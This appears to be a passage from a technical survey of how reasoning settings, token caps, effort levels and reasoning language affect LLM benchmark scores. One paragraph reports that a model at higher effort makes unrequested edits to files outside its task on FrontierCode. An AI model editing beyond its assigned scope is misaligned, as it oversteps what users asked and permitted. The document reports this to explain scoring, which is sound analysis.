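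| Condition | Token cap | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 16 | 43.1% | 39.6% |
| Requested answer | 1,024 | 56.6% | 53.3% |
| Prompted chain of thought | 3,072 | 95.5% | 90.2% |
| Built-in reasoning | 30,720 | 84.6% | 85.5% |
| Built-in reasoning, cut at the lower cap | 3,072 | 79.9% | 51.7% |

With the larger cap, built-in reasoning still scored lower than a prompt with a single sentence asking for steps, by 10.9 points on GSM8K and 4.7 on MATH-500. But the cap cut off 11.4% of the built-in outputs on GSM8K and 12.8% on MATH-500, and all of these counted as wrong. If they had all reached correct answers, the averages would have been 96.0% and 98.3%, both higher than the prompted scores. The averages alone therefore don't show which kind of reasoning is more accurate.

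The results for individual models are more informative, because nearly all the unfinished outputs came from three models: Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The following averages separate these three from the other five.

| Benchmark | Models | Outputs cut off | Prompted | Built-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Five that mostly finished | 0.1% | 94.8% | 95.3% |
| GSM8K | Three that often did not | 30.0% | 96.8% | 66.9% |
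| MATH-500 | Five that mostly finished | 0.9% | 89.0% | 96.7% |
| MATH-500 | Three that often did not | 32.5% | 92.3% | 66.8% |

When the models had enough tokens to finish, built-in reasoning was about as accurate as prompted reasoning on grade-school problems and 7.7 points more accurate on competition problems. The overall averages suggest nearly the opposite.

Qwen3.6-27B is the clearest case of a token cap lowering a score. It scored 92.9% on MATH-500 with a trigger sentence and 74.9% with built-in reasoning. The cap cut off 25.1% of its built-in outputs, which accounts for all of its errors to within rounding, so the lower score isn't good evidence of a loss of ability. Scoring only the finished outputs could overstate its accuracy, since those problems may have been easier. The safest way to report the result is as a range, counting every unfinished output as wrong for the lower bound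 and as right for the upper bound.

An unfinished output gives a user no answer, so 84.6% is a fair measure of how the eight models perform with these settings, but it is poor evidence of how well they reason. The grade-school problems don't require 30,000 tokens, since only 0.2% of prompted GSM8K outputs across the full panel hit a cap one-tenth that size. One possible cause of the unfinished outputs is greedy decoding, which can leave a model repeating the same passage because no random choice breaks the loop.

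Lowering the cap on built-in reasoning to 3,072 tokens reduced scores by 4.7 points on GSM8K and by 33.8 on MATH-500, where the problems are harder and the traces presumably longer. Under greedy decoding, a lower cap produces the same text up to the cutoff, so evaluators can measure the effect of different caps by generating once with a high cap, cutting the stored outputs at several lengths and scoring each version. This method doesn't show how a model would behave if it were told its budget, since it might then write less.

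Evaluators should therefore report the token cap and the share of outputs that reached it alongside each score. Anthropic gives both for OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about historical US Treasury documents. Runs that exhaust the output limit count as incorrect, and none of Fable 5.1's runs reached the limit of 128,000 tokens. In multi-step tasks, limits on time and the number of actions can have the same effect as a token cap. Anthropic notes that earlier versions of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, were very sensitive to timeouts, and version 4.0 gives models more time.

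### Where written reasoning helps

By 2024, chain-of-thought prompting was standard practice for almost any kind of question. To check whether the results justified this, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. The average gain from a chain of thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as tracking objects or sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other tasks, accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without.

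They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K but were close to zero on questions about common sense, language understanding and reading. On MMLU, up to 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

Sprague and colleagues explain this by splitting a problem into planning, where the model turns the question into equations or rules, and execution, where it works them out. Written steps helped mainly with execution. This explains why they do little for questions that have no agreed formal method to carry out, such as where on a river a person could catch water in a cup. On the tasks where a chain of thought helps most, the models did better when they wrote only the plan and passed it to a symbolic solver than when they carried it out in writing.

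These models predate the widespread use of built-in reasoning, and their direct answers were requested rather than forced, which can understate the gain from a chain of thought. The same pattern appears in newer models and against a stricter baseline. Ariel and colleagues found that a chain of thought raised scores on the symbolic tasks in BIG-Bench Hard by 14.5 points more than on its language tasks when compared with requested answers, and by 18.2 points more when compared with forced ones. On HotpotQA, a chain of thought raised scores by an average of 0.9 points compared with requested answers and lowered them by 1.3 compared with forced ones.

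Written reasoning can also lower accuracy, as Liu and colleagues (2025) found on a task with an artificial grammar, where it hurt strong models more than a weak one. Preet and colleagues (2026) report that turning on built-in reasoning added 2.10 to 12.74 points, depending on the model. Ariel and colleagues list both studies.

Kim and colleagues tested built-in reasoning on practical programming. Terminal-Bench-LILT has 300 command-line tasks in ten languages other than English. Each task depends on local knowledge that its instructions don't state, such as which Czech words must not end a line. The researchers took 19 hard tasks from this benchmark and 19 from the original English Terminal-Bench, removed the time limits, and ran three models with reasoning on and off. GPT-5.5 improved with reasoning on. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change, although the models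 wrote between 1.4 and 2.7 times as many tokens with reasoning on.

With reasoning on, the three models scored 60.0% to 65.3% on the English tasks but 10.5% to 35.8% on the multilingual ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that reasoning doesn't make up for missing local knowledge. This fits the earlier finding about execution, since a model that doesn't know a typographic rule can't derive it by writing more steps.

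The two null results are weaker evidence than they look. With only 19 tasks in each set, a moderate improvement could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The multilingual tasks were also classed as hard because six models had mostly failed them with reasoning at its default level, which excluded any task that reasoning had already made easy. Gemini's "off" setting also still allowed some reasoning. The result is good evidence that more reasoning doesn't make these models succeed on tasks they usually fail, but weak evidence about its effect on the other 281 tasks.

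### One benchmark at six effort levels

Changing a model's effort level can affect its score more than switching to a rival model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six settings. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark maintained by ARC Prize, is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on whether the model succeeds and how few actions it needs. ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The table gives the cost of each run to the nearest hundred dollars.

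| Effort level | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

In the Standard harness, raising the effort from low to max adds 45.2 points. In the other harness, all six settings score within 3.2 points of each other near the top of the scale, which is too close to tell which is best. So the value of extra reasoning depends on whether the model can keep it. When the harness discards the hidden reasoning after each move, the model has to rebuild whatever its notes left out, and higher effort probably helps it do that.

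Max is the cheapest effort setting in both harnesses, although people usually expect more effort to cost more. In the Standard harness, it costs just over half as much as medium, a saving of $22,000, and scores 24 points higher. A model that reasons more per move probably needs fewer moves, and each move requires another paid request.

The bottom row is puzzling because "none" beats "low" by 17.7 points in the Standard harness, and according to OpenAI's documentation, Astra doesn't accept an effort of "none". Perhaps the harness sent no effort level in these runs and the model used its default. That would fit the Standard score and cost, which are both close to those for medium. Whatever the explanation, it would be a mistake to read 35.2% as Astra's score without reasoning.

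More effort can also lower a score. On FrontierCode, a benchmark of changes to real software projects, Claude Fable 5.1 scores highest at medium effort. Anthropic attributes the decline above that level to the scoring rule, which fails any solution that edits a file outside the task. At higher effort, the model more often makes small unrequested changes, such as adding a comment in a neighbouring file, but its pass rate on the correctness criteria keeps rising. The lower score is therefore evidence of more unrequested edits rather than worse programming.

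### Equal tokens, equal cost or best setting

When models have several effort levels, the choice of which levels to compare can decide which model comes out ahead. On the extended version of FrontierCode, Fable 5.1 scores 63.6% at its best setting, and its predecessor, Fable 5, scores 64.9% at its best. When both run at medium effort, Fable 5.1 is slightly ahead and costs about half as much per task, but Fable 5 is ahead when both run at max.

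The argument for comparing methods at equal token counts is that generating more tokens uses more computation, and a method that uses more computation should do better. Sprague and colleagues argue that a fair test of chain-of-thought would give direct answering the same amount of computation, for example by combining direct answers from several prompts. Similarly, a vote over ten solutions should be compared with one solution that is allowed ten times the tokens. Within one model, equal-token comparisons are a sound way to find out whether a particular use of tokens is worthwhile.

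A common token cap works less well for comparisons between models. Models divide text into tokens differently, and a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. A common cap also penalises models that learned to write at length. At 3,072 tokens on MATH-500, the eight models in the experiment above scored 38.5 points lower with built-in reasoning than with a trigger sentence, mostly because they reached the cap before finishing.

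Comparing models at equal cost avoids some of these problems, because the price reflects both the model's size and the length of its output. It is also the comparison buyers want. On CursorBench, Cursor's test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 at medium effort scored 68.0% for $3.53 per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol at max scored 67.2% for $5.69. Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines several benchmarks into one index, gave GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 the same score of 53 at max effort, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63.

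But developers set prices for commercial reasons, and a price change can alter a model's place in such a comparison overnight even though the model is the same. The price of an open-weight model also depends on who runs it. Cost is therefore a good guide to what to buy on a given date, but weak evidence about the models themselves.

Comparing each model at its best setting suits questions about what models can do at all, because a small token budget can hide a model's ability to solve a class of problems. The best setting can be hard to find, since the highest level does not always score best. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports that Opus 5 scored slightly worse at max than at xhigh on two benchmarks. Running every level and keeping the highest score inflates the result, because each score is partly luck and the highest tends to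 be a lucky one. This bias favours models with more levels to choose from. An evaluator can avoid it by choosing the level on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

It is usually best to publish the score, token count, cost and share of unfinished outputs at every reasoning level, so that readers can make whichever comparison they need. If evaluators can afford to test only one level, the highest is usually better than the default for measuring ability, because defaults differ between developers. The default is better evidence of what most users get.

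## Choosing the language of reasoning

When a benchmark's questions are not in English, the evaluator has to choose which language the model reasons in, as well as how much it reasons. The evaluator can give the model a Thai word problem and have it reason in Thai or in English, or give it only an English translation. Any of these runs can produce a figure labelled as the model's score on Thai.

### The four languages of a run

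Every run has an *input language* (the question), an *instruction language* (the directions and worked examples in the prompt), a *reasoning language* (the trace) and an *output language* (the final answer). All four can differ, and each is a separate possible cause of a wrong answer.

| Language | Example in a Thai run | Possible cause of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The problem is in Thai | The model misread the problem |
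| Instruction | "Think step by step" is in English | The model misunderstood what to do |
| Reasoning | The steps are in Thai | The model made a mistake that it would not have made in another language |
| Output | The answer is in Thai | The model worded a correct answer badly, or the scorer could not read it |

*DEEPSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Southeast Asian languages, includes maths problems in Ilocano, a language of the Philippines, that use the word "lawas" to mean "week". In the related language Cebuano, the same word means "body", and in several failed solutions the models wrote about health instead of time. Switching the reasoning to English would not help a model that has already misread the word.

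The instruction language can change a score on its own. In *Is Translation All You Need?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) the same questions with instructions in either the question's language or English, without asking it to reason step by step. Average accuracy on the multilingual maths benchmark MGSM was 34.4% with native-language instructions and 41.1% with English ones. On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 52.2% with native-language instructions and 63.0% with English ones. The model could still write out steps, so the English instructions may have helped partly by leading it to reason more, or to reason in English.

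Worked examples can matter even more. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*, the paper that introduced MGSM, reports two PaLM-540B runs that both fit the label "Thai questions, English reasoning". The model scored 49.6% on Thai problems when the prompt contained Thai example questions with English solutions, and 17.2% when the example questions were in English too.

The output language matters least when the answer is a number, as in MGSM, which uses the digits 0 to 9 in every language. It matters more when the model has to copy an answer from a passage. Han and colleagues found that models often wrote Western digits when a passage used the numerals of a language such as Burmese or Khmer, so the answer no longer matched the text. The output language also matters when the answer is a piece of writing. Asking SEA-LION-v4-27B, a model adapted to Southeast Asian languages,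 to summarise an article in English and then translate the summary raised its chrF score by 4.4 points in languages with little training data and by 1.0 in the others. The chrF score measures how many short character sequences a text shares with a reference.

### Four conditions on MGSM

MGSM contains the first 250 test problems from GSM8K, translated by professionals into Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. The original experiments compared four conditions, with up to six worked examples in each prompt. In one of them, Google Translate translated each problem into English before it was given to the model.

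| Condition | PaLM-540B, average | PaLM-540B, Thai | GPT-3, Telugu | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 18.6% | 16.8% | 0.8% | Understanding the problem and solving it without written steps |
| Native-language chain of thought | 48.1% | 52.8% | 0.4% | Understanding the problem and reasoning in the same language |
| English chain of thought | 51.3% | 49.6% | 5.6% | Understanding the problem in its own language and reasoning in English |
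| Translation into English | 55.0% | 50.8% | 42.8% | The translator's work and the model's reasoning in English |

The averages include English, where the last three conditions are the same run and PaLM scored 62.4%. The averages for the other ten languages are 18.3%, 46.7%, 50.1% and 54.2%.

A low score in one condition can mislead, as the Telugu column shows. Given 250 problems in Telugu, GPT-3 solved one (0.4%) when it reasoned in Telugu and 14 when it reasoned in English, so changing only the language of reasoning helped little. It solved 107 when it received the problems in English. It could do much of the mathematics but could hardly read the Telugu questions, so the 0.4% is poor evidence about its reasoning.

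PaLM scored highest on the Thai problems when it reasoned in Thai, but only 3.2 points, or eight problems, higher than when it reasoned in English. The standard error of a score near 50% on 250 problems is also about 3.2 points, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

When problems are translated before a model sees them, its score depends on the translator as well as the model. Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT solved 61.1% of the MGSM problems when it read them untranslated and reasoned in English. Translating them into English first with Google Translate raised the score to 73.9%, but using NLLB, an open translation model, left it almost unchanged at 61.0%. Even with Google's translations, PaLM solved fewer problems (54.2%) than it did with the English originals (62.4%).

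These figures are now out of date. Han and colleagues extended MGSM to more languages, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved an average of 96.4% of the problems across eight languages with little training data, including Lao and Ilocano. But evaluators still use the same conditions, and harder benchmarks raise the same problems of interpretation.

### Varying the question and the trace separately

Changing the language of the question and the language of the trace together leaves it unclear which of them affected the score. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, propose a design that separates the two. Their paper, from October 2026, is a protocol without results. For each language L other than English, it has four cells:

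| | Trace in L | Trace in English |
|---|---|---|
| Question in L | C1 | C2 |
| Question in English | C3 | C4 |

Let each label also stand for the accuracy in that cell. The effect of the question's language is then C1 − C3 when the trace is in L and C2 − C4 when the trace is in English. The effect of the trace's language is C1 − C2 for questions in L and C3 − C4 for questions in English. The two trace effects may differ, and the size of that difference is the interaction:

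(C1 − C2) − (C3 − C4) = C1 − C2 − C3 + C4 = (C1 − C3) − (C2 − C4)

The right-hand side shows that the difference between the two question effects is the same number.

Suppose that L is Thai and a model scores 70% in C1, 75% in C2, 60% in C3 and 85% in C4. Reasoning in Thai lowers its score by 5 points on Thai questions and 25 on English ones, so the interaction is −5 − (−25) = 20 points. A positive interaction like this would mean that the model benefits from keeping the question and the trace in the same language. The model reasons almost as well in Thai as in English only when the question is also in Thai. An evaluator who never ran C3 would see only the 5-point loss and might assume that it also applies to English questions.

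Zhu and Wang plan to start with 240 problems in English and seven other languages. A program generates each problem in a language-neutral form, and templates then express it in all eight languages. Every answer also has a fixed, language-neutral form, so the output language cannot affect the comparison. Each of three open-weight models attempts every problem under 22 conditions, with C1 to C3 for each of seven languages and one shared C4. With three token budgets for the trace, this comes to 47,520 runs. The analysis counts each run under its assigned language, whether or not the model complied.

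The budgets matter because the same text takes more tokens in some languages than in others. Han and colleagues found that GPT-5's tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, needs almost seven times as many for Lao as for English, while Gemini 3 Pro's needs 2.3 times as many. A cap that leaves plenty of room for an English trace could therefore cut off a Lao one, making the model look weak at reasoning in Lao. If the score gap between two trace languages closes as the budget grows, the cap was probably causing much of it. Zhu and Wang plan to test for this. The interaction they formally hypothesise is between trace language and budget, but the interaction between question language and trace language can be calculated from the same cells.

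Interactions are hard to measure precisely. With 250 problems and scores near 50%, the standard error of the interaction would be about 6.3 points if the four cells were independent. Using the same problems in every cell should reduce it, but Zhu and Wang still found in a trial calculation, based on assumed effects, that they would need 2,352 problems instead of 240. They will set the final number after a pilot.

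However precisely it is estimated, the trace effect measures the effect of telling a model which language to reason in. A model told to reason in Thai may write less, try another method or fail to finish, and C1 − C2 includes the effects of all these changes. The contrast is therefore a good guide to what happens when a developer changes the instruction, but it does not compare the same reasoning written in two languages. The design also does not treat the instruction language as a separate factor, so an evaluator who adopts it should keep the instructions in one language across all four cells, changing only the name of the language requested.

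### Where models lose accuracy

Three of the four cells exist for MGSM. Native-language chain of thought is C1, English chain of thought is C2, and the English originals are C4. The translation condition is an imperfect C4 because its English questions contain translation errors. Direct answers fall outside the design because they have no reasoning trace. C3 is missing because nobody in the 2022 experiments asked a model to read an English problem and reason in Thai. Without C3, an evaluator cannot calculate C1 − C3, C3 − C4 or the interaction.

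The remaining cells still allow one way of dividing the gap between working entirely in L and working entirely in English:

C1 − C4 = (C1 − C2) + (C2 − C4)

In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) ran the same three cells with models that write traces of up to tens of thousands of tokens. They call C1 "Target-CoT", C2 "En-CoT" and C4 "En-Only". The table compares the 2022 models with Qwen3-8B-Base, which Barua and colleagues fine-tuned on 20,000 English reasoning traces. The first two score columns are averages over the non-English languages, ten on MGSM and nine on the other benchmarks.

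| Model and benchmark | C1 | C2 | C4 | Trace effect, C1 − C2 | Question effect, C2 − C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, MGSM | 23.7% | 29.2% | 53.6% | −5.5 | −24.4 |
| PaLM-540B, MGSM | 46.7% | 50.1% | 62.4% | −3.4 | −12.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH-500 | 62.0% | 90.4% | 94.6% | −28.4 | −4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2024 and 2025 | 15.9% | 40.1% | 42.3% | −24.2 | −2.2 |

For the older models, most of the gap between C1 and C4 came from the language of the question. The newer model reads other languages well, at least for mathematics, and most of its gap came from having to reason in them. This is partly because its fine-tuning taught it to write long traces only in English, and partly because the problems are harder, so there is more reasoning to get wrong. The split could be different if calculated through C3 instead, since the two calculations agree only when there is no interaction between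 question language and reasoning language.

Barua and colleagues tested four sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on the AIME problems. When the larger models reasoned in English, they came close to their English-only scores in most languages. Even at 32 billion parameters, switching the reasoning from English to the language of the question lowered accuracy by 28.8% on average. The 7-billion model working entirely in English did at least as well as the 32-billion model did in any other language.

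The types of error also changed with the language of reasoning. Barua and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the errors of a 70-billion-parameter model in the same series. When the model reasoned in English, 47.6% of its wrong answers came from a faulty step and 0.7% from badly formed output, such as endless repetition. When it reasoned in the question's language, the shares were 34.4% and 11.3%. In the accuracy figures, a correct answer also counted as wrong if the trace was in the wrong language.

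English had less of an advantage on easier questions. Barua and colleagues also used *MMLU-ProX*, a multilingual test of many academic subjects on which the models wrote traces two to four times shorter than on AIME. Reasoning in the question's language was competitive with reasoning in English, except in the languages with the least training data, and the 32-billion-parameter model did better in Chinese and French than in English. They attribute this to the shorter traces, which give a model fewer chances to go wrong. That is plausible, but MMLU-ProX also differs from AIME in being multiple-choice and covering much more than mathematics.

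A poor C1 score can also be a sign of missing training. When Barua and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on only 1,000 traces translated into Telugu, its AIME accuracy with Telugu reasoning was 15.3%, compared with 3.3% after fine-tuning on 20,000 English traces. This is good evidence that much of the loss in Telugu came from the model's training, which developers can change.

### How general the advantage of English is

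Han and colleagues compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the native language across 12 Southeast Asian languages. They used MGSM for mathematics and IndoMMLU, a collection of Indonesian exam questions, for biology, chemistry and physics. Reasoning in English was as good or better throughout. The difference was clearest in languages with little training data and in science, where the open-weight models Gemma-3-12B and SEA-LION-v4 did markedly better when reasoning in English. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the comparison, the language of reasoning made almost no difference in mathematics.

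But the language of the instructions changed along with the language of reasoning. Han and colleagues wrote the whole prompt in English when they asked for English reasoning, and translated all of it, into Lao for example, when they asked for native-language reasoning. Liu and colleagues showed that the language of the instructions can matter by itself. *DEEPSEA* is therefore good evidence for writing the whole prompt in English and asking for English reasoning, but weaker evidence that the language of the reasoning makes the difference.

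For their main results, Han and colleagues used a prompt that kept the instructions in English and asked for reasoning in the language of the problem. This prompt differs from the English-reasoning one in little more than the language it asks for, so comparing the two would isolate the effect of the reasoning language. Comparing it with the fully translated prompt would isolate the effect of the instruction language.

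The main results also suggest that a strong model may have less to gain from reasoning in English than a weaker one. Gemini 3.7 Flash, reasoning in the language of the problem, scored 96.4% in mathematics and 86.1% in science in the eight languages with the least training data, compared with 99.2% and 86.5% in English. If English performance is roughly the ceiling, reasoning in English could add about 2.8 points in mathematics and 0.4 in science. The choice of language could matter far more for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 36.2% in mathematics in those eight languages and 93.2% in English.

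English is not always the best language, even for translated questions. *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined three models of 70 to 72 billion parameters on MGSM and the science benchmark GPQA in 17 languages. Some models scored higher in other languages than in English, including languages with little training data. The questions were in those languages too, so the results don't isolate the effect of the reasoning language.

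They also measured how often a model got at least one answer right when it answered each question in several languages. With four randomly chosen languages, Qwen2.5-72B answered 70.0% of the GPQA questions correctly at least once, compared with 65.9% for four attempts in English. With a majority vote over the four answers, English scored higher, at 53.6% compared with 51.7% for the mixed languages.

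The first pair of figures looks less impressive when compared with guessing. GPQA has four options per question, so four random guesses would include the right one 68% of the time. Changing languages may help mainly by spreading a model's answers over more options. That could still be useful with a reliable way to pick the right answer, but Gao and colleagues found no selection method that worked consistently. Their results justify testing English against other languages for each model, but they do not provide a better general rule.

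### Questions that depend on a culture

Most of this evidence comes from translated questions that have the same answer in every language. Such *parallel* benchmarks make languages easy to compare. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), for example, provides the same 11,829 questions in 29 languages, so a lower score in Thai cannot come from a harder set of Thai questions. But a question that keeps the same answer when translated into 28 languages is unlikely to depend much on any one of them.

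Other questions no longer test the same knowledge once they are translated. If an exam asks which character completes a Chinese idiom, an English version may give away the answer or make the question meaningless. Liu and colleagues looked for this effect in M3Exam, a collection of school exam questions from different countries, by comparing language and social science questions with their English translations.

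The effect of translating questions into English depended on the model. Translation lowered the scores of Qwen1.5-72B and Yi-34B, which are both strong in Chinese, on the Chinese questions. It raised the scores of Llama-2-70B, which was trained mostly on English text, in every language. ChatGPT improved in only some languages. Translation seems to help when a model's difficulty in reading the original lowers its score more than the translator's mistakes and omissions do.

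Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in real requests sent to ChatGPT. They sampled 50 requests in each of ten languages and used GPT-4 Turbo to grade the responses. ChatGPT did better with the original wording in Japanese, Chinese and Spanish, while translation more often helped in languages with less training data. GPT-4 Turbo also classified 18% to 50% of the requests, depending on the language, as needing local cultural knowledge. A benchmark made only of translated questions would leave out much of what these users asked. However, the grades may be biased toward either the original or the translated responses, and 50 requests per language is a small sample.

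This is evidence against translating such questions first, but only weak evidence about reasoning in English. In C2, the model reasons in English but can still read and quote the original Chinese idiom, which translation removes. The exam experiment changed the language of the question and did not compare Chinese and English traces on the same Chinese questions. English reasoning could still hurt on these questions, for instance if the model paraphrases an idiom in English and then works from the paraphrase. Testing that requires running C1 and C2 on culturally specific items, with the same instructions in both. The models in these experiments are also several generations old, and newer ones that read the originals better should gain less from translation.

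Evaluators can at least report scores separately for questions that depend on local knowledge and those that don't. Xuan and colleagues note that *Global MMLU*, a benchmark in 42 languages, labels its questions as culture-sensitive or culture-agnostic. These labels let evaluators check whether a rule for choosing the reasoning language raises the overall score but lowers it on culture-sensitive questions.

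### Which condition to report first

A multilingual benchmark usually has one headline score per language, so its designers have to choose which prompting condition to use for that score. Barua and colleagues argue that models should be tested on reasoning in the user's language. People who cannot read English find it harder to check an English trace, reproduce the solution or see where it went wrong. English reasoning may also be worse for tasks rooted in a particular language or culture. A headline score based on it could also hide the large losses that Barua and colleagues found in C1. *DEEPSEA* uses reasoning in the user's language for its main results.

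The opposing view is that a benchmark should measure how often people get a correct answer to a question in their language. If English reasoning gives more correct answers, requiring Thai reasoning understates what the model can do for a Thai speaker. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* recommended English steps as a baseline because they did as well as native-language steps or better in most languages. The argument is stronger for models that hide their reasoning, because the user has no steps to check.

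For a claim about correct answers, the best main condition is probably the original question with no required reasoning language, since most users do not set one. The evaluator should still record which language the model used. Zhu and Wang plan to include this free-choice condition, but only as a check on their main results. For a tutoring system, native-language reasoning should come first, because a correct answer is a failure if the student cannot follow the steps. Results for translation into English are better reported separately, with the translator named, since changing only the translator can change the score by more than ten points.

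## When the model does not reason in the language requested

A model told to reason in Thai may start in Thai and switch to English, or never use Thai. If evaluators don't check the traces, they will report a score for reasoning in English as one for reasoning in Thai. They can check by measuring *language compliance*, the share of traces written in the requested language.

### Measuring compliance

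Evaluators have to run a language detector on the trace alone, because a model can reason in English and then answer in Thai. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) used langdetect, which builds its language profiles from Wikipedia. They warn that it can misclassify short mathematical expressions and mixed-language text. When they asked one model to reason in Chinese about English problems, langdetect labelled 88% of the traces Chinese, 1% English and 11% some other language, though some of that 11% is probably detector error.

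Formulas make a trace's language harder to detect because they consist mostly of digits and Latin letters in any language. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes the mathematics, splits the rest into sentence-like segments and classifies up to 60 of them, spread over the whole trace. A trace complies if at least half of these segments are in the requested language. On 609 traces, the measured shares correlated at 0.98 with those from a language model acting as judge. The detector chooses only among the languages in the test, which prevents stray labels, but it could not recognise an added language until the researchers extended its list.

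For languages with their own script, counting letters is simpler. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, strip out code and formulas, then compute

g = Greek letters / (Greek letters + Latin letters)

and report the share of traces with g of at least 0.9. This can't separate Spanish from English, and a ratio for the whole trace can hide an English passage in the middle. To find such passages, they label the language of every sentence by hand in about 150 traces per condition. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, uses a much weaker test, which counts a trace as Japanese if it contains a single character of hiragana, one of the Japanese scripts.

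Suppose a model asked to reason in Greek writes ten sentences of equal length, seven in Greek and three in English. The trace complies under the half-the-segments rule but fails under the 0.9 rule. Under a single-character rule, one Greek word would have been enough. Compliance figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless they are close to 0% or 100%.

Mixed traces also differ in why the language changes. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes several patterns in the traces of QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. Sometimes the model only inserts a stock English phrase such as "Final answer" into a Chinese trace. At other times it switches entirely to another language after it runs into difficulty or flags an error. Because this second kind of switch depends on how well the reasoning is going, non-compliant runs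 are hard to analyse.

### An instruction and an opening sentence

Qi and colleagues compared two ways of getting a model to reason in a chosen language. The first was an instruction in the prompt. The second was to start the model's reasoning trace with "By request, I will start thinking in [language]", translated into that language, and have the model continue from there.

The tests covered six open models, four distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and two from the Skywork-OR1 series, in the 11 languages of MGSM. The 370 questions came from MGSM, GPQA and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. GPT-4o mini translated the AIME and GPQA questions. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the instruction alone and the second is for the run with the opening sentence.

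| Model | AIME, compliance | AIME, accuracy | MGSM, compliance | MGSM, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 49.0% → 86.6% | 4.8% → 2.7% | 54.0% → 86.1% | 28.6% → 21.8% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 48.5% → 90.7% | 17.4% → 8.3% | 79.3% → 93.9% | 50.5% → 48.9% |
| R1-Distill 14B | 40.9% → 95.9% | 27.2% → 14.4% | 83.2% → 97.0% | 68.1% → 63.9% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% | 94.0% → 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
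| Skywork-OR1 7B | 27.6% → 84.1% | 31.2% → 17.2% | 72.8% → 92.1% | 57.3% → 51.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 32.9% → 95.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% | 83.1% → 98.6% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

On AIME, the opening sentence greatly increased compliance and lowered every model's accuracy. All six models also lost accuracy on GPQA, where the 32B distilled model fell from 40.3% to 33.4%.

That model's accuracy did not fall on MGSM, but this is weak evidence that reasoning in other languages does not reduce accuracy on easy problems. The model already reasoned in the requested language 94.0% of the time with only an instruction, so the opening sentence changed the language of few traces. The other five models, which had complied less often, all lost accuracy on MGSM.

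The AIME averages may also understate how much accuracy fell on the traces that changed language. For the 32B distilled model, compliance rose by 51.6 points and accuracy fell by 8.5. If the whole loss came from the traces that changed language, accuracy on those fell by about 8.5 / 0.516 = 16 points. This is a rough estimate, because the opening sentence may also have lowered accuracy on traces that would have complied anyway. Some of the loss may come from the cap of about 16,000 tokens, which leaves less room for reasoning in languages that need more tokens for the same text.

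When models were given only an instruction to think in a particular language, whether they complied depended heavily on the language. The 32B distilled model wrote 96.7% of its traces in English when told to think in French about French AIME problems, so a "French reasoning" score from these runs is in effect a score for reasoning in English. On Japanese problems with an instruction to think in Japanese, it wrote 80.2% of its traces in Chinese and 8.8% in Japanese. It almost always complied with requests for Russian. Qi and colleagues saw the same problem with French in the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

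### Compliance in later work

These results are from 2025, and an opening sentence has since proved less reliable on other models. *ExpLang* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started the traces of three Qwen3 models in 12 languages other than English. Between 49% and 74% of the traces were in the requested language, depending on the model and benchmark. The loss of accuracy also varied. On MATH-500, with a cap of 4,096 tokens, the 4B model scored 79.4% when its traces started in English and 75.7% when they started in the other languages, while the 32B model scored 80.2% and 80.3%. But a third of the 32B model's traces that started in the other languages were not in the language requested, so its similar scores do not show that it reasons equally well in all of them.

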